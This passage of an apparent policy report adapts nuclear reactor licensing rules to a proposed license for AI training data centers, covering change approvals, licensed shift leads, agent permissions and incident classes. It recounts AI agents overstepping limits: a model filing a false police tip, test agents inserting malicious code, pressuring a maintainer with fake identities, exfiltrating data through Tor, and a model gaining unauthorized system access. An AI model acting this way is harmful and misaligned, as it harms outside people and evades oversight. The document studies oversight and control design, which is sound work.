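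The trouble at San Onofre began with a model of steam flow, which is a reason for caution here. The case also supports the approach, because a serious comparison of the model with measurements would have been more likely to expose the error than the 50.59 paperwork was.

In *Comments of the Attorneys General of Illinois, California, New Mexico, Washington, Colorado* (2026), eleven states oppose the whole July package. They object mainly to other parts of it, such as the definition of construction and the rules on quality assurance, but several of their objections also apply to 50.59. They argue that the NRC shouldn't leave safety decisions to the companies it regulates, particularly for new designs with little operating history. They also warn that when an agency routinely grants exceptions, "the exceptions swallow the rule". They want the NRC to reserve flexible options for companies with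 good safety records and to publish every request to use one.

The states' point about track records is the most useful for a compute license, because no AI company has a track record yet. A new regulator could start by letting owners make only a narrow range of changes without approval, then widen that range for owners whose evaluations prove reliable.

### Six changes to the example facility

An AI version of the test would consist of three questions: whether a change alters an operating limit in the license, whether it affects a safeguard or a calculation that the safety analysis relies on, and whether it makes an analyzed accident more likely or a new kind of accident possible. The test gives these results for six changes at the example facility.

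| Change | Approval | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Driver update | No, if tests succeed | May affect the activity logs |
| Chip replacement | No for the same model; yes for faster chips | Faster chips alter the licensed computing rate |
| Fifth hall | Yes, before startup | The license covers four halls |
| Run ten times larger | Yes, in stages | Nobody can rule out new capabilities |
| New training method | Depends on what it changes | May weaken monitoring |
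| Internet access for agents | Yes, after any hearing | Makes a new kind of accident possible |

A driver is the software that lets a computer's operating system control its chips. If the activity logs get their data through the driver, a faulty update could leave jobs unrecorded, so the update screens in. The owner could install the update on a few racks, run the known job from the weekly log test, and write up the result. If neither the logs nor any other safeguard depends on the driver, the update screens out.

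Replacing a broken chip with an identical one is maintenance, but replacing all 25,000 in one hall with chips twice as fast raises the facility's peak rate by a quarter, to about 3.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The facility could then do about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in the seven days allowed for overdue evaluation results, up from 6 × 10²⁵. The license should state a peak rate, so that the owner would need an amendment to exceed it. The regulator could grant the amendment before holding a hearing, since the faster chips create no new kind of accident. Under the NRC's 1999 approach, the owner could install the chips at its own risk and run them at reduced speed until the regulator approved the amendment.

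New chips may also round numbers slightly differently. According to an NRC record, a commenter suggested an example during work on the 50.59 guidance in which an engineer moves a calculation to another type of computer and gets results that differ by less than 1 percent, which the commenter considered "essentially the same". That standard is hard to apply to training, because tiny rounding differences build up and can produce quite different weights. The owner would do better to compare how the finished models behave.

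The owner could build a fifth hall under the general license for construction but would need a license amendment before starting it. If the hall copied the first four, the regulator would only have to examine the differences. The fifth hall would add a quarter to the original computing rate. If the owner planned to use both the hall and the faster chips for the same training run, the regulator should review them together, as a 50 percent increase.

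Under the draft license, a run ten times larger than any in the safety analysis would need the regulator's written consent. The regulator could give that consent in stages. Opponents might argue, as they did at San Onofre, that this consent amends the license and therefore entitles them to a hearing. Congress could avoid that dispute by stating in the law that staged consent is a decision under the existing license.

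A new training method could produce a very different model without using more computing power. The owner should be free to change the order of the training data or the size of each training step, but should need approval to give a model new kinds of rewards, or to use a method that makes the model's written reasoning harder to read if the safety analysis depends on staff reading it. Experiments below 10²⁴ FLOP, less than three hours of the facility's time, could go ahead without approval, provided that every other limit still applied.

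Giving agents internet access in a training hall would change the list of approved connections, which alone would require an amendment. It would also let a model attack outside systems, an accident that the original analysis ruled out because the model was offline. The owner would object to waiting about nine months for a hearing. The owner could instead store copies of web pages inside the facility, which opens no connection. Alternatively, the regulator could hold a single hearing on a standard monitored gateway that any licensee could then install.

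### Changes that come too fast for the test

Section 50.59 suits a plant where a change takes months to design. If the example facility's staff made 50 software changes a day, or about 18,000 a year, and each written evaluation took four hours, the evaluations would occupy about 40 people full time. A report every 24 months would list some 36,000 changes, many involving models the owner had already retired.

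Automated screening would remove most of that work, but somebody has to specify which changes matter. The number of altered lines is a poor guide, because one wrong character in the scoring code used in training can alter almost everything a model does. In 2019, OpenAI researchers described how a coding mistake reversed the sign of a reward during training, and the model learned to produce sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only after the run had finished. By contrast, a reactor engineer can usually trace which systems a new pump will affect.

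The test also needs a stable baseline. A model in training changes every day even if nobody edits the code. Comparing it only with yesterday's version would hide gradual drift, as with the rising accident dose. Ninety daily changes that each raised a risk by 1 percent would together raise it by about 145 percent. A compute license should therefore require each change to be compared with both the previous version and the last one the regulator approved.

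### A change plan agreed in advance

The FDA had a similar problem with medical devices that use AI. A company that sells software for finding strokes on brain scans may want to retrain it whenever new data arrives, but a significant change to a device normally needs a new application. In 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. The company can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

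For the example facility, part of such a plan might look like this.

| Change | Test | When the owner must stop and ask |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and system updates | Run the update on 250 accelerators for a day | A test job is missing from either log, or a power cutoff fails |
| Replacement chips | Evaluate the same model on old and new chips | Scores differ by more than they do between repeated tests on the old chips |
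| Listed changes to training | Train a small model with the new method | Monitoring catches fewer planted violations than before |

The owner would automatically send each result to the regulator on the same day. The regulator would spend its time judging whether the tests were good enough, much as the NRC would under its proposal on calculation methods. The plan would exclude larger runs and new outside connections.

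The FDA's approach works well partly because a stroke detector performs one task, and doctors can establish the right answer for each scan. A frontier model has no fixed set of tasks. A small model may also pass a test that a large one trained the same way would fail, so the first large training run with a new method should still need the regulator's approval.

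## Licensing the people at the controls

An NRC license lets a company run a reactor, but the company's staff need their own licenses to operate the controls. The administrative controls in the plant's license cover everyone else on site.

Regulators designing a compute license would have to decide whether anyone at an AI data center needs a personal license like a reactor operator's. The reactor rules were written for plants where a few identifiable people control the hazard from one room. At an AI company, hundreds of researchers may be able to start a computing job from their laptops, and the company's AI agents increasingly can too.

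### Who may operate a reactor

The NRC's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* creates two kinds of license. A reactor operator may work the controls, and a senior reactor operator may also direct other operators. "Controls" means equipment that directly affects the reactor's power level or reactivity (how readily the chain reaction grows). Trainees may use the controls if a licensed operator is present and directing them.

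Some other equipment, such as valves in the steam system, can change the reactor's power indirectly. Under 10 CFR 50.54, staff may adjust this equipment only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls.

Paragraph (m) of the same rule sets the minimum crew. A site with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift. A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and another licensed person must be at the controls. Two running reactors that share a control room need two senior operators and three operators.

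Under paragraph (x), the company may depart from its license conditions or technical specifications in an emergency if the public needs protection immediately and no permitted action would obviously work as well. A senior operator must approve the departure beforehand, and the company must tell the NRC within an hour. Without this rule, a crew might waste time during an accident working out whether the right action was legal.

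### Exams, simulators and pass rates

An applicant for an operator's license needs an employer to request the exam, certify that the applicant has finished the employer's training, and show that it needs another operator. The applicant must have made at least five significant changes to a reactor's power or reactivity, either at the plant or on a simulator. A physician examines each operator before licensing and every two years afterward.

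The written exam for operators has 75 multiple-choice questions, and senior operators answer 25 more, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2024). Exam writers sample topics at random from published catalogs of the knowledge and abilities the job requires. At least six questions cover basic theory. The extra questions for senior operators cover topics such as the conditions in the plant's license, the reasons for its operating limits, and the procedure for approving changes.

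An operator must answer 60 of 75 questions correctly, or 80 percent, to pass. A senior operator needs 80 percent overall and 70 percent on the 25 senior questions, according to NRC's *Examination Schedule and Results*. A senior applicant who answered all 25 correctly could therefore pass with 55 of the other 75, a score that would fail an ordinary operator.

Applicants also take an operating test. NRC examiners walk them through the plant, asking them to perform or explain tasks, and then watch them handle faults in a simulator. A simulator built to match the plant must reproduce the plant's control room and respond as the plant would. If applicants use it for their five required changes, its physics must match the plant's latest load of fuel. The owner must keep testing the simulator against the plant's actual or predicted behavior and correct any differences. In April 2026 the NRC proposed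 new guidance that would endorse a 2018 industry standard for these simulators, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Guide for Nuclear Plant Operator Training Simulators* (2026).

An operator's license lasts six years and covers only the plant it names. To keep it active, the operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. Operators also requalify continuously, in training cycles of up to 24 months that each include a written exam, and they take an operating test every year, according to the rule's text on FindLaw.

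Operators must also take random drug and alcohol tests, and they generally may not work more than 16 hours in any 24-hour period or 72 hours in any seven days. The NRC (2026) has proposed simplifying the testing program. One change would let an outside administrator run a combined testing pool, which Pillsbury says would be especially relevant to plants with small staffs.

In fiscal year 2016, the NRC examined 502 people, and about 95 percent of operator applicants and 94 percent of senior operator applicants passed. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Performance Trends* reports that pass rates for operators stayed about the same from 2013 to 2022, while rates for senior operators rose, mainly because they did better on the operating test.

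Plants wrote about 93 percent of the 2016 exams, subject to NRC approval. Older results raise slight doubts about that arrangement. In fiscal 1995, when the NRC still wrote most exams, 90 percent of operator applicants passed the written part and 97 percent passed the operating test, according to NRC (1996). Between 87 and 90 percent must have passed both, so the failure rate had fallen by at least half by 2016. Better training could explain the drop, but so could easier questions. Employers also have good reason to hold back applicants who are likely to fail.

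Examiners can also grade too strictly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Commendable Effort* describes how a licensing board found that NRC staff had graded one senior operator candidate's 2012 test more strictly than the tests of others in the class. The board ordered the NRC to issue the license. An AI regulator would need a similar appeals process, particularly if its examiners had to judge how well people handled an unfamiliar situation.

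### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

The operators on duty at Three Mile Island in March 1979 had all passed the NRC's exams. When a relief valve stuck open, a light on the control panel went out because the valve had been sent the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve, and steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water up into the pressurizer, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure. The instruments so showed that tank filling up while the reactor was losing water.

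The operators at Three Mile Island had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because that makes the pressure hard to control. To keep it from filling, they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

President Carter's commission on the accident, led by John Kemeny, found that the operators' training had met NRC standards and that the standards were too low. An applicant could fail the questions on emergency procedures and still pass the exam with a high enough average. The simulator the operators had used couldn't show falling pressure together with a rising water level. A relief valve had stuck open at the similar Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and operators there had also cut back the cooling. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues, but the warning didn't reach the crew at Three Mile Island.

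The NRC raised the pass mark from 70 to 80 percent and set a minimum score for each section of the written exam. It put a technical adviser on every shift and later tightened the staffing rule. Plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that crews could respond to symptoms, such as low pressure, before they knew which accident was happening. In 1987 the NRC revised Part 55 to require suitable simulators, and most plants built one that matched their own control room.

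The utilities also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, fearing that another accident at any one plant could close them all. INPO sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each site about every two years. It grades the plant and reports privately to the company's chief executive, and the industry's insurer uses the grades to help set premiums. INPO also runs the accreditation of training programs, and the NRC relies heavily on it.

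Confidentiality encourages plant staff to be frank with INPO, but it prevents people living nearby from seeing the grades. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million and fined more than 30 operators individually.

AI companies could set up something like INPO without waiting for Congress, and they would probably report near misses more readily to each other's engineers than to a regulator. But nuclear utilities had little to lose by helping each other because they mostly served separate territories. AI companies compete for the same customers, and an engineer visiting from a rival might learn things worth billions of dollars.

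### Reactors that need less from their operators

The NRC has started to relax these requirements for reactors that can stay safe without human action. Part 53 has a category called generally licensed reactor operators. The plant trains and tests these operators under an approved program. They hold a general license, so the NRC doesn't examine or license each person. Part 53 also lets a company justify its own crew size instead of using the fixed numbers in 50.54(m).

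In its microreactor proposal, Part 57, the NRC went further and asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, which could eventually mean a reactor with nobody at the controls.

The September 2026 proposal would revise Part 55. One of its aims, according to gHale, is "flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff." The comment period closed on November 9, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC's Routine Nuclear Plant License Tweaks*, and the existing exams and crew sizes still apply.

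Under Part 53's general license, the NRC can let companies examine their own operators because the designer has shown that the plant will be safe even if its operators do nothing. The same arrangement would appeal to an AI regulator, which wouldn't need its own exam, but nobody can show that a frontier training run will be safe if its staff do nothing. Automatic stops respond only to the triggers that someone thought to include, and staff have to deal with the rest.

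### Who would hold the license at an AI data center

The person who starts a training run most resembles a reactor operator, but starting a run usually takes a single command, and software does much of the restarting. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips. At the same rate per chip, the example facility's 90-day run on 100,000 chips would stop and restart about 4,300 times, too often for a licensed person to usefully approve each restart.

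The person who approves the run has more influence over whether it should happen than the people at the controls. At OpenAI, that means the senior leaders who can veto a run after reading its safety case. They have time to read, ask questions and get advice, so an exam would add little. Naming the approver in the license and requiring their signature would be more useful, because the company could not later attribute the decision to a committee.

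The person who can stop the run is the closest match to a senior reactor operator. That person may have to respond to an alert at 3 a.m. with incomplete information, when stopping unnecessarily would be expensive. Training and practice matter most in that situation, so that person should be the one who needs a license.

The definition of "controls" would need to change too. For the example facility, it could cover any command that starts, enlarges or resumes a large run, opens an outside connection, or disables a means of stopping a model. Setting the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) affects the model more than most of these commands do, but it wouldn't count because the safety analysis and the change rules already cover it.

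A control-room screen that reports a job as stopped because the software sent a stop command has the same flaw as the valve light at Three Mile Island. The person on duty should also see the hall's measured power use, which would fall sharply if 25,000 chips had really stopped working.

### The case for a personal license, and its problems

Licensing individuals lets the regulator hold a person responsible, as well as a company that can treat fines as a cost of business. The regulator can suspend that person's license, as the NRC can suspend a reactor operator's. The license also establishes in advance who has the authority to stop a run. Otherwise, an engineer who sees something worrying at night may spend half an hour looking for a vice president to approve a stop, which is long enough for the model's weights to be copied out over an unapproved connection.

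A license can also make it easier to refuse an order. Federal law protects nuclear workers from retaliation if they refuse to break safety law and have told their employer why. Part 55 weakens this protection because an operator's license expires when their employment ends. An operator fired for refusing an order therefore also loses the license, and needs a new employer to request another. A license for AI staff should belong to the person and remain valid between jobs.

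The most serious objection is that nobody has agreed on what an operator exam should test. Reactor exams rest on physics and decades of operating reports. If a model's written reasoning mentioned the system that monitors it, but the model did nothing wrong, experts would disagree about whether to pause the run, so an exam couldn't fairly mark either answer wrong. An exam might also teach operators a wrong habit and make them confident in it, as happened with the pressurizer.

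Engineers can compare a reactor simulator with the reactor, but they can't build a simulator of an AI model that doesn't exist yet. Data center staff could still practice on a small model deliberately trained to misbehave. This would test whether they read the logs correctly and stop the right job, but it wouldn't show how a stronger model would behave.

There may not be enough qualified people to fill the licensed posts. Filling one post around the clock takes about 5.5 people, allowing for leave and training, so filling one at each of 300 sites would take about 1,650. The NRC examined only 502 applicants in 2016. Existing companies could also use the requirement to keep out competitors, especially if applicants needed experience that they could get only at a large AI company. Part 55 already favors experienced people, because the NRC may waive the exam for someone who has recently worked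 at a comparable plant.

These objections are strong against a general exam in AI safety but much weaker against an exam on one building's operating limits, alarms and emergency procedures, because those subjects have right answers. Most of the extra topics for senior reactor operators are of this kind.

### AI agents as operators

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae. That figure covers writing code, not launching training runs, but an agent that writes a training script can usually start the run too if it has access to the chips.

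Part 55 doesn't work for AI operators, since an AI agent can't take a medical exam or lose its livelihood. Requiring a licensed person to approve everything agents do would also fail, because the reviewers would soon be approving jobs without reading them. If agents submitted 500 jobs a day and each took ten minutes to review, the reviews would take 83 hours a day, or more than ten people's full shifts.

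A better rule would depend on the action. It would let an agent start small jobs and stop any job, because a mistaken stop costs money but is easy to undo. It would not let an agent start a large run, resume one that a person had paused, or change who has the authority to stop a run. An agent that monitors a run also shouldn't be a copy of the model being trained.

AI agents would still be essential for monitoring, because no person can read the output of 100,000 chips. The licensed person would depend on the agents' alerts much as reactor operators depend on instruments. The license should require the owner to test those alerts as regularly as reactor owners test their instruments.

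### A minimal version for the example facility

The example facility could start with one licensed role, the shift lead, who has authority over all four halls. The conditions might read as follows.

1. A licensed shift lead must be on site whenever any hall is running. A second trained person must be on duty, and one of the two must always be at the monitoring desk.
2. The shift lead may pause or isolate any hall without asking anyone. If the shift lead does so for safety reasons, the hall may restart only when a shift lead and the approver named in the license both agree in writing.
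3. A run above 10²⁶ FLOP may start only after the named approver has signed for it and the shift lead has given the command. Automatic restarts after hardware faults need no further approval.
4. In an emergency, the shift lead may depart from any license condition if that is necessary to stop a model or close a connection. The owner must report this to the regulator within an hour.
5. AI agents may start jobs below 10²⁴ FLOP and may pause any job. They may not start larger jobs, resume a job that a person has paused, or act as shift lead.
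6. The owner may not punish anyone for ordering a pause in good faith.

Condition 4 is narrower than the reactor rule because it never allows anyone to start a run or open a connection. It would still cover some awkward cases, such as cutting power to the whole site when that might disable electronic locks the license requires.

The licensing exam could consist of 40 questions on the facility's own license and procedures, with a separate pass mark for the emergency questions. Applicants would then take two unannounced drills. In one, an inspector would connect an unapproved cable carrying only test data. In the other, a small model would try to get around its restrictions while the main screen falsely showed that its job had stopped. To pass this second drill, the applicant would have to check the power reading and isolate the hall. Shift leads would repeat both drills every six months, because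 a data center's equipment and software change faster than a reactor's.

Filling both posts would take about 11 people. At $300,000 each, they would cost $3.3 million a year, about as much as the owner loses when one hall sits idle for four days. Unnecessary pauses would cost more. If the owner leased two halls to another developer, the shift lead could also stop the tenant's run, so the lease should specify who pays for a false alarm.

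## Siting and emergency planning

If radioactive material escapes a reactor's containment building, the people nearby depend on distance and an evacuation plan. The NRC checks both before it licenses a plant. An AI regulator would need much of the emergency planning but could skip most of the siting rules, because harm that travels over a network doesn't weaken with distance.

### How far away people must live

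10 CFR Part 100 requires every reactor to have an exclusion area, where the owner controls all activity and can make anyone leave. A low-population zone surrounds this area, with few enough residents that authorities could evacuate or shelter them. The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people must be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as the zone's outer edge.

Applicants work out these distances by assuming an accident in which much of the fuel melts but the containment building holds and leaks only at its expected rate. A person may receive no more than 25 rem at the edge of the exclusion area during the worst two hours, or at the edge of the low-population zone during the whole release. That dose is about 80 years of natural background radiation, and under the linear model it adds roughly one percentage point to a person's risk of dying of cancer. The NRC uses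 the figure to judge sites and designs, and doesn't consider it an acceptable dose for the public.

Emergency plans cover a larger area because containment might fail. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring plans for two emergency zones. Within 10 miles, people may have to evacuate or stay indoors. Within 50 miles, authorities may have to keep contaminated milk, crops and water away from consumers. World Nuclear News' *US regulator approves methodology for SMR emergency planning* traces the 10-mile figure to a 1978 report based on large reactors.

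The NRC's *Emergency preparedness for small modular reactors and other new technologies* (2023) added an alternative emergency planning rule, 10 CFR 50.160, for small reactors and those not cooled by ordinary water. An applicant can base its emergency planning zone on the area where someone could receive more than 1 rem over 96 hours, taking into account how likely each accident is.

A plume spreads sideways and upward as it drifts downwind, so it thins. As a rough rule, the dose is inversely proportional to distance to the power of 1.5. If an accident would give someone at the site boundary, half a mile from the reactor, 25 rem over 96 hours, the dose at *r* miles would be 25 × (0.5/*r*)^1.5 rem.

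| Distance | Dose over 96 hours |
|---|---|
| 0.5 miles | 25 rem |
| 1 mile | 8.8 rem |
| 3 miles | 1.7 rem |
| 4.3 miles | 1 rem |
| 10 miles | 0.28 rem |
| 50 miles | 0.025 rem |

The planning zone for this reactor would extend 4.3 miles. A release one-tenth as large would reduce the zone to 0.9 miles, and a release one twenty-fifth as large would reduce it to the site boundary. World Nuclear News reports that NuScale's method could produce a zone that small.

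Weather can make the calculation wrong. In 2011, rain and snow brought fallout from Fukushima down on Iitate, a village about 25 miles from the plant, and a month after the accident began, the government told residents to leave. When the NRC first proposed scalable zones, critics, including some regulators, worried that shrinking them would be dangerous, according to Utility Dive. Their concern is reasonable, because the size of the zone depends on the owner's accident analysis. If that analysis leaves out a severe accident because it seems too unlikely, officials outside the site will have no plan for it if it happens.

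### The July 2026 proposals

The NRC now wants to offer the scalable zone to every reactor, including large ones already operating. Using it would be optional, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). Power Magazine reports that the proposal would also relax some requirements for public warning systems and pre-startup exercises. The NRC would still have to find reasonable assurance that authorities can and will protect the public.

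The same package would divide reactors into two tiers for siting. Tier 1 reactors, whose worst accidents are smaller, could follow less prescriptive siting rules, while Tier 2 reactors would stay under the current ones. The NRC would still prefer sites with few people nearby, but it would allow a more populated site if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it.

Weighing benefits is a real change, because a plant's value to the grid doesn't reduce anyone's dose. It also makes siting decisions harder to predict, because a company can calculate a dose in advance but not how much benefit the NRC will consider enough.

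### Shoreham

A smaller planning zone also means fewer governments have to cooperate. The Shoreham plant in New York shows why owners care about that.

The Long Island Lighting Company began building the Shoreham nuclear plant on the north shore of Long Island in 1973. In February 1983, with the plant nearly finished, the Suffolk County legislature voted 15 to 1 that no evacuation plan could protect residents. Long Island is narrow, and people living east of the plant would have had to drive toward it to escape. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county.

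The company wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic and warn the public. A state court ruled in 1985 that a private company had no authority to do those jobs. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules to let it assume that officials who refused to plan would still respond in a real emergency and would probably follow the company's plan. The NRC issued a full-power license in April 1989.

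By then the company had already agreed, in February 1989, to sell Shoreham to the state for one dollar and never run it commercially, in return for higher electricity rates. The plant had cost about $5.5 billion and had produced the equivalent of roughly two days of full power during low-power tests.

The county was well placed to judge whether an evacuation would work, because its police and bus drivers would have had to carry it out. But it reached its conclusion ten years after construction began, when the company had already spent most of the money. The NRC's new assumption did help another plant, Seabrook in New Hampshire. Seabrook got its license in 1990, even though part of Massachusetts was inside the 10-mile zone and the state had refused to take part in planning.

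A compute license could create the same kind of veto by accident. If it required the county sheriff to sign a plan for responding to armed intruders at the example facility, a county that opposed the facility because of its water use could refuse to sign. The owner would then have four finished halls it couldn't start. The license should instead require the owner to offer the sheriff a plan and training before groundbreaking, and let a federal agency take over the role if the sheriff declines.

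### Why a data center has no safe distance

Harm sent over a network does not weaken with distance, so the exponent in the dispersion formula is zero. A signal carrying an attack crosses the United States by optical fiber in about 25 milliseconds. Someone who copies a model's weights can run them in any country. Even if a model helped someone plan a physical attack, the attacker would choose where it happened.

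Moving the example facility from a suburb to a desert would therefore leave these risks unchanged. A 10-mile emergency planning zone would miss the people at risk at either site, and in the desert it would contain nobody.

Some effects of a data center fade with distance. Noise from a single fan or generator drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Backup fuel is a local fire and spill hazard. Diesel generators supplying all 200 megawatts would burn about 14,000 gallons an hour, so a day's reserve would be about 336,000 gallons. The site also draws on the local grid and perhaps the local water supply. Ordinary zoning, fire, air and water permits address these effects, so a compute license should not cover them. It should also leave out environmental review.

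### What does depend on the site

Jurisdiction is the clearest exception. An American regulator could send an inspector to a data center in Texas the same day but would need the host government's permission to enter one in Abu Dhabi. If the owner linked a foreign data center to the example facility for a training run, the regulator might be able to stop only part of the run. The license should therefore prohibit such links unless the host country has agreed to inspections.

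Physical security needs also vary by site. Part 100 requires that a reactor site allow adequate security measures. If intruders could reach the server racks in 20 minutes and the nearest police were 40 minutes away, the owner's guards would have to hold them off for another 20. A remote site might therefore need more guards than a suburban one.

eCFR's *Emergency preparedness for small modular reactors, non-light-water reactors* also requires a reactor owner using 50.160 to analyze hazards at nearby industrial, military and transport facilities that could interfere with its emergency plan. The owner of the example facility should do the same, because a leak at a neighboring chemical plant could force everyone out, including the guards and the shift lead.

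Network isolation is easier at some sites than others. At a site with two fiber routes in guarded ducts, an inspector can trace both in a day. In a building shared with telecommunications companies, hundreds of cables belonging to others may pass within reach of the racks, and the owner can't open most of them.

A regulator could cover all of this in a short site review, without population limits or dose calculations. Most data centers on land the owner controls would pass.

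### Emergency classes and the 15-minute rule

Emergency planning is more useful than siting to someone drafting rules for AI data centers, because much of it concerns who decides, whom they notify and how quickly. The NRC has four emergency classes for power reactors.

| Class | Typical situation |
|---|---|
| Unusual event | The plant may have become less safe, but no release requires a response |
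| Alert | The plant has become, or may become, substantially less safe; any release should be small |
| Site area emergency | Major safety functions have failed or probably will; dangerous doses should stay within the site |
| General emergency | The core is melting or may soon melt, and containment could fail; people outside may need protection |

For each class, the plan lists emergency action levels, which are the instrument readings or events that place an emergency in that class. Once the evidence is available in the control room, the crew has 15 minutes to declare the emergency, then another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. It must call the NRC immediately afterward, and no later than an hour after the declaration.

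Section 50.160 also requires the owner to have a main and a backup way of reaching each organization, and a way for recipients to confirm that a message is genuine. Every quarter, the owner must list what its emergency team should be able to do, and it must keep records of its performance for the previous eight quarters.

### Three AI incidents and how long they took to report

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

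The police learned of the tip 81 days later, when Anthropic told them on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

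Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this case with others that had minimal effects. The company notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. Unlike a reactor operator, it was not required to call a particular regulator within a fixed time.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, responded much faster to a more serious incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched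 off some of the developers' safeguards.

The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. They notified the software platform GitHub before AISI published its account on August 4.

The hour is impressive, but the agents had already been active for up to three days. AISI acknowledges that it caught them through general monitoring and had nothing designed to monitor the test as it ran.

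A notification deadline achieves little if nobody is looking for incidents, as a third case shows. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to a real outside system during a test in January 2026, and that Anthropic found out in August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) had missed the set containing the transcript of this incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

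| Incident | First known action | Discovery | Affected parties notified |
|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | July 18 | By October 7 | October 7 |
| AISI cybersecurity test | July 25 | July 28 | GitHub by August 4 |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By September 9 |

Reactor instruments usually reveal an accident within minutes, so the NRC can start the deadline for declaring an emergency when the evidence reaches the control room. In two of these AI cases, the evidence could go unread in a log for weeks or months. A compute license therefore needs a deadline for reviewing the logs as well as one for declaring an emergency.

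### Four incident classes for the example facility

The license could define the classes as follows. All notification times run from the moment staff declare the incident.

| Class | What has happened | Tell the regulator | Tell the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal fault | A model got around a restriction, but nothing left the facility | 7 days | Not needed |
| 2. Alert | Staff found an unapproved connection, or a model may have reached an outside system | 1 hour | Not yet |
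| 3. Outside incident | A model acted on an outside person or system without permission, and staff have stopped it | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| 4. General emergency | Model weights have left, or a model is acting outside and staff can't stop it | 15 minutes | 1 hour |

Staff would have 30 minutes to choose an emergency class after an alert reaches the monitoring desk. That is twice as long as a reactor crew gets, because reading a model's logs takes longer than reading a pressure gauge. Staff who couldn't decide between two classes would declare the higher one and could downgrade it later. The shift lead could isolate a hall without waiting for a classification.

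The classes need action levels that leave little room for argument. For example, staff could declare a class 2 alert when they find 20 gigabytes of outgoing traffic they can't explain. That much data is 4 percent of the size of the compressed weights and would take about four and a half hours to send at 10 megabits per second.

To prevent long gaps like Anthropic's, staff would also have to scan the records of every job with outside access within seven days. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to review the false tip by July 25. If the scan had caught it, the police would have heard by July 26 instead of October 7. The false tip and the attempt to insert malicious code would both have been class 3 incidents. If the project had accepted the code and others had begun downloading it, that incident would have risen to class 4.

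Automated scans can miss violations, as Anthropic's first search did. To measure how many they miss, the owner could plant a few known violations in each week's records and report how many the scan found. The regulator should penalize an owner for skipping scans or withholding a discovery, but not for finding an old incident late. Otherwise, a company that suspected a problem in its old logs would have a reason not to check them.

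Warning the people affected is harder for an AI data center than for a reactor, whose owner knows every county in the emergency planning zone before startup. Nobody could have listed the Philadelphia police in advance as a contact for a test on random web pages. The plan should name the contacts that staff will need in most emergencies, such as the regulator, the federal cybersecurity agency, the facility's network providers and the largest software platforms, and say who will look up any others. The regulator could also run a phone line for recipients to verify warnings, since a police officer told that an AI has sent in a false tip may well suspect a prank.

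Unlike reactor sirens, which are meant for everyone downwind, these warnings should usually be private at first. Publishing the details of a break-in may help other attackers before the victim has fixed the flaw. Anthropic left the organizations in its October report unnamed partly for this reason. A public account within 30 days would be a reasonable default, with more time if the flaw is still unfixed.

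The owner should test the contacts every quarter without warning. If the plan lists 12 contacts and each answers 95 percent of the time, the chance that all 12 answer is 54 percent. If each contact has an independent, equally reliable backup, the chance of reaching either the contact or the backup in all 12 cases is 97 percent.

Reactor emergency plans also cover returning to the affected area. For a data center, the equivalent would be cleaning up what a model left behind. In the British incident, one agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used these instructions. AISI worked with GitHub to remove the material left behind. Before restarting a hall after a class 3 or 4 incident, the owner of the example facility should have to show that it has found and closed every account its models opened, or list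 any it couldn't close.

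## How long a license lasts and how its terms can change

A reactor license can bind its owner to operating limits, staffing rules and emergency plans for 40 years, and the NRC can then extend it. 10 CFR Part 54 covers renewal, and 10 CFR 50.109 covers new requirements for plants that already have a license. A data center license would also need rules for renewal and new requirements, but the chips it covers may be obsolete within a few years.

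### Why reactor licenses last 40 years

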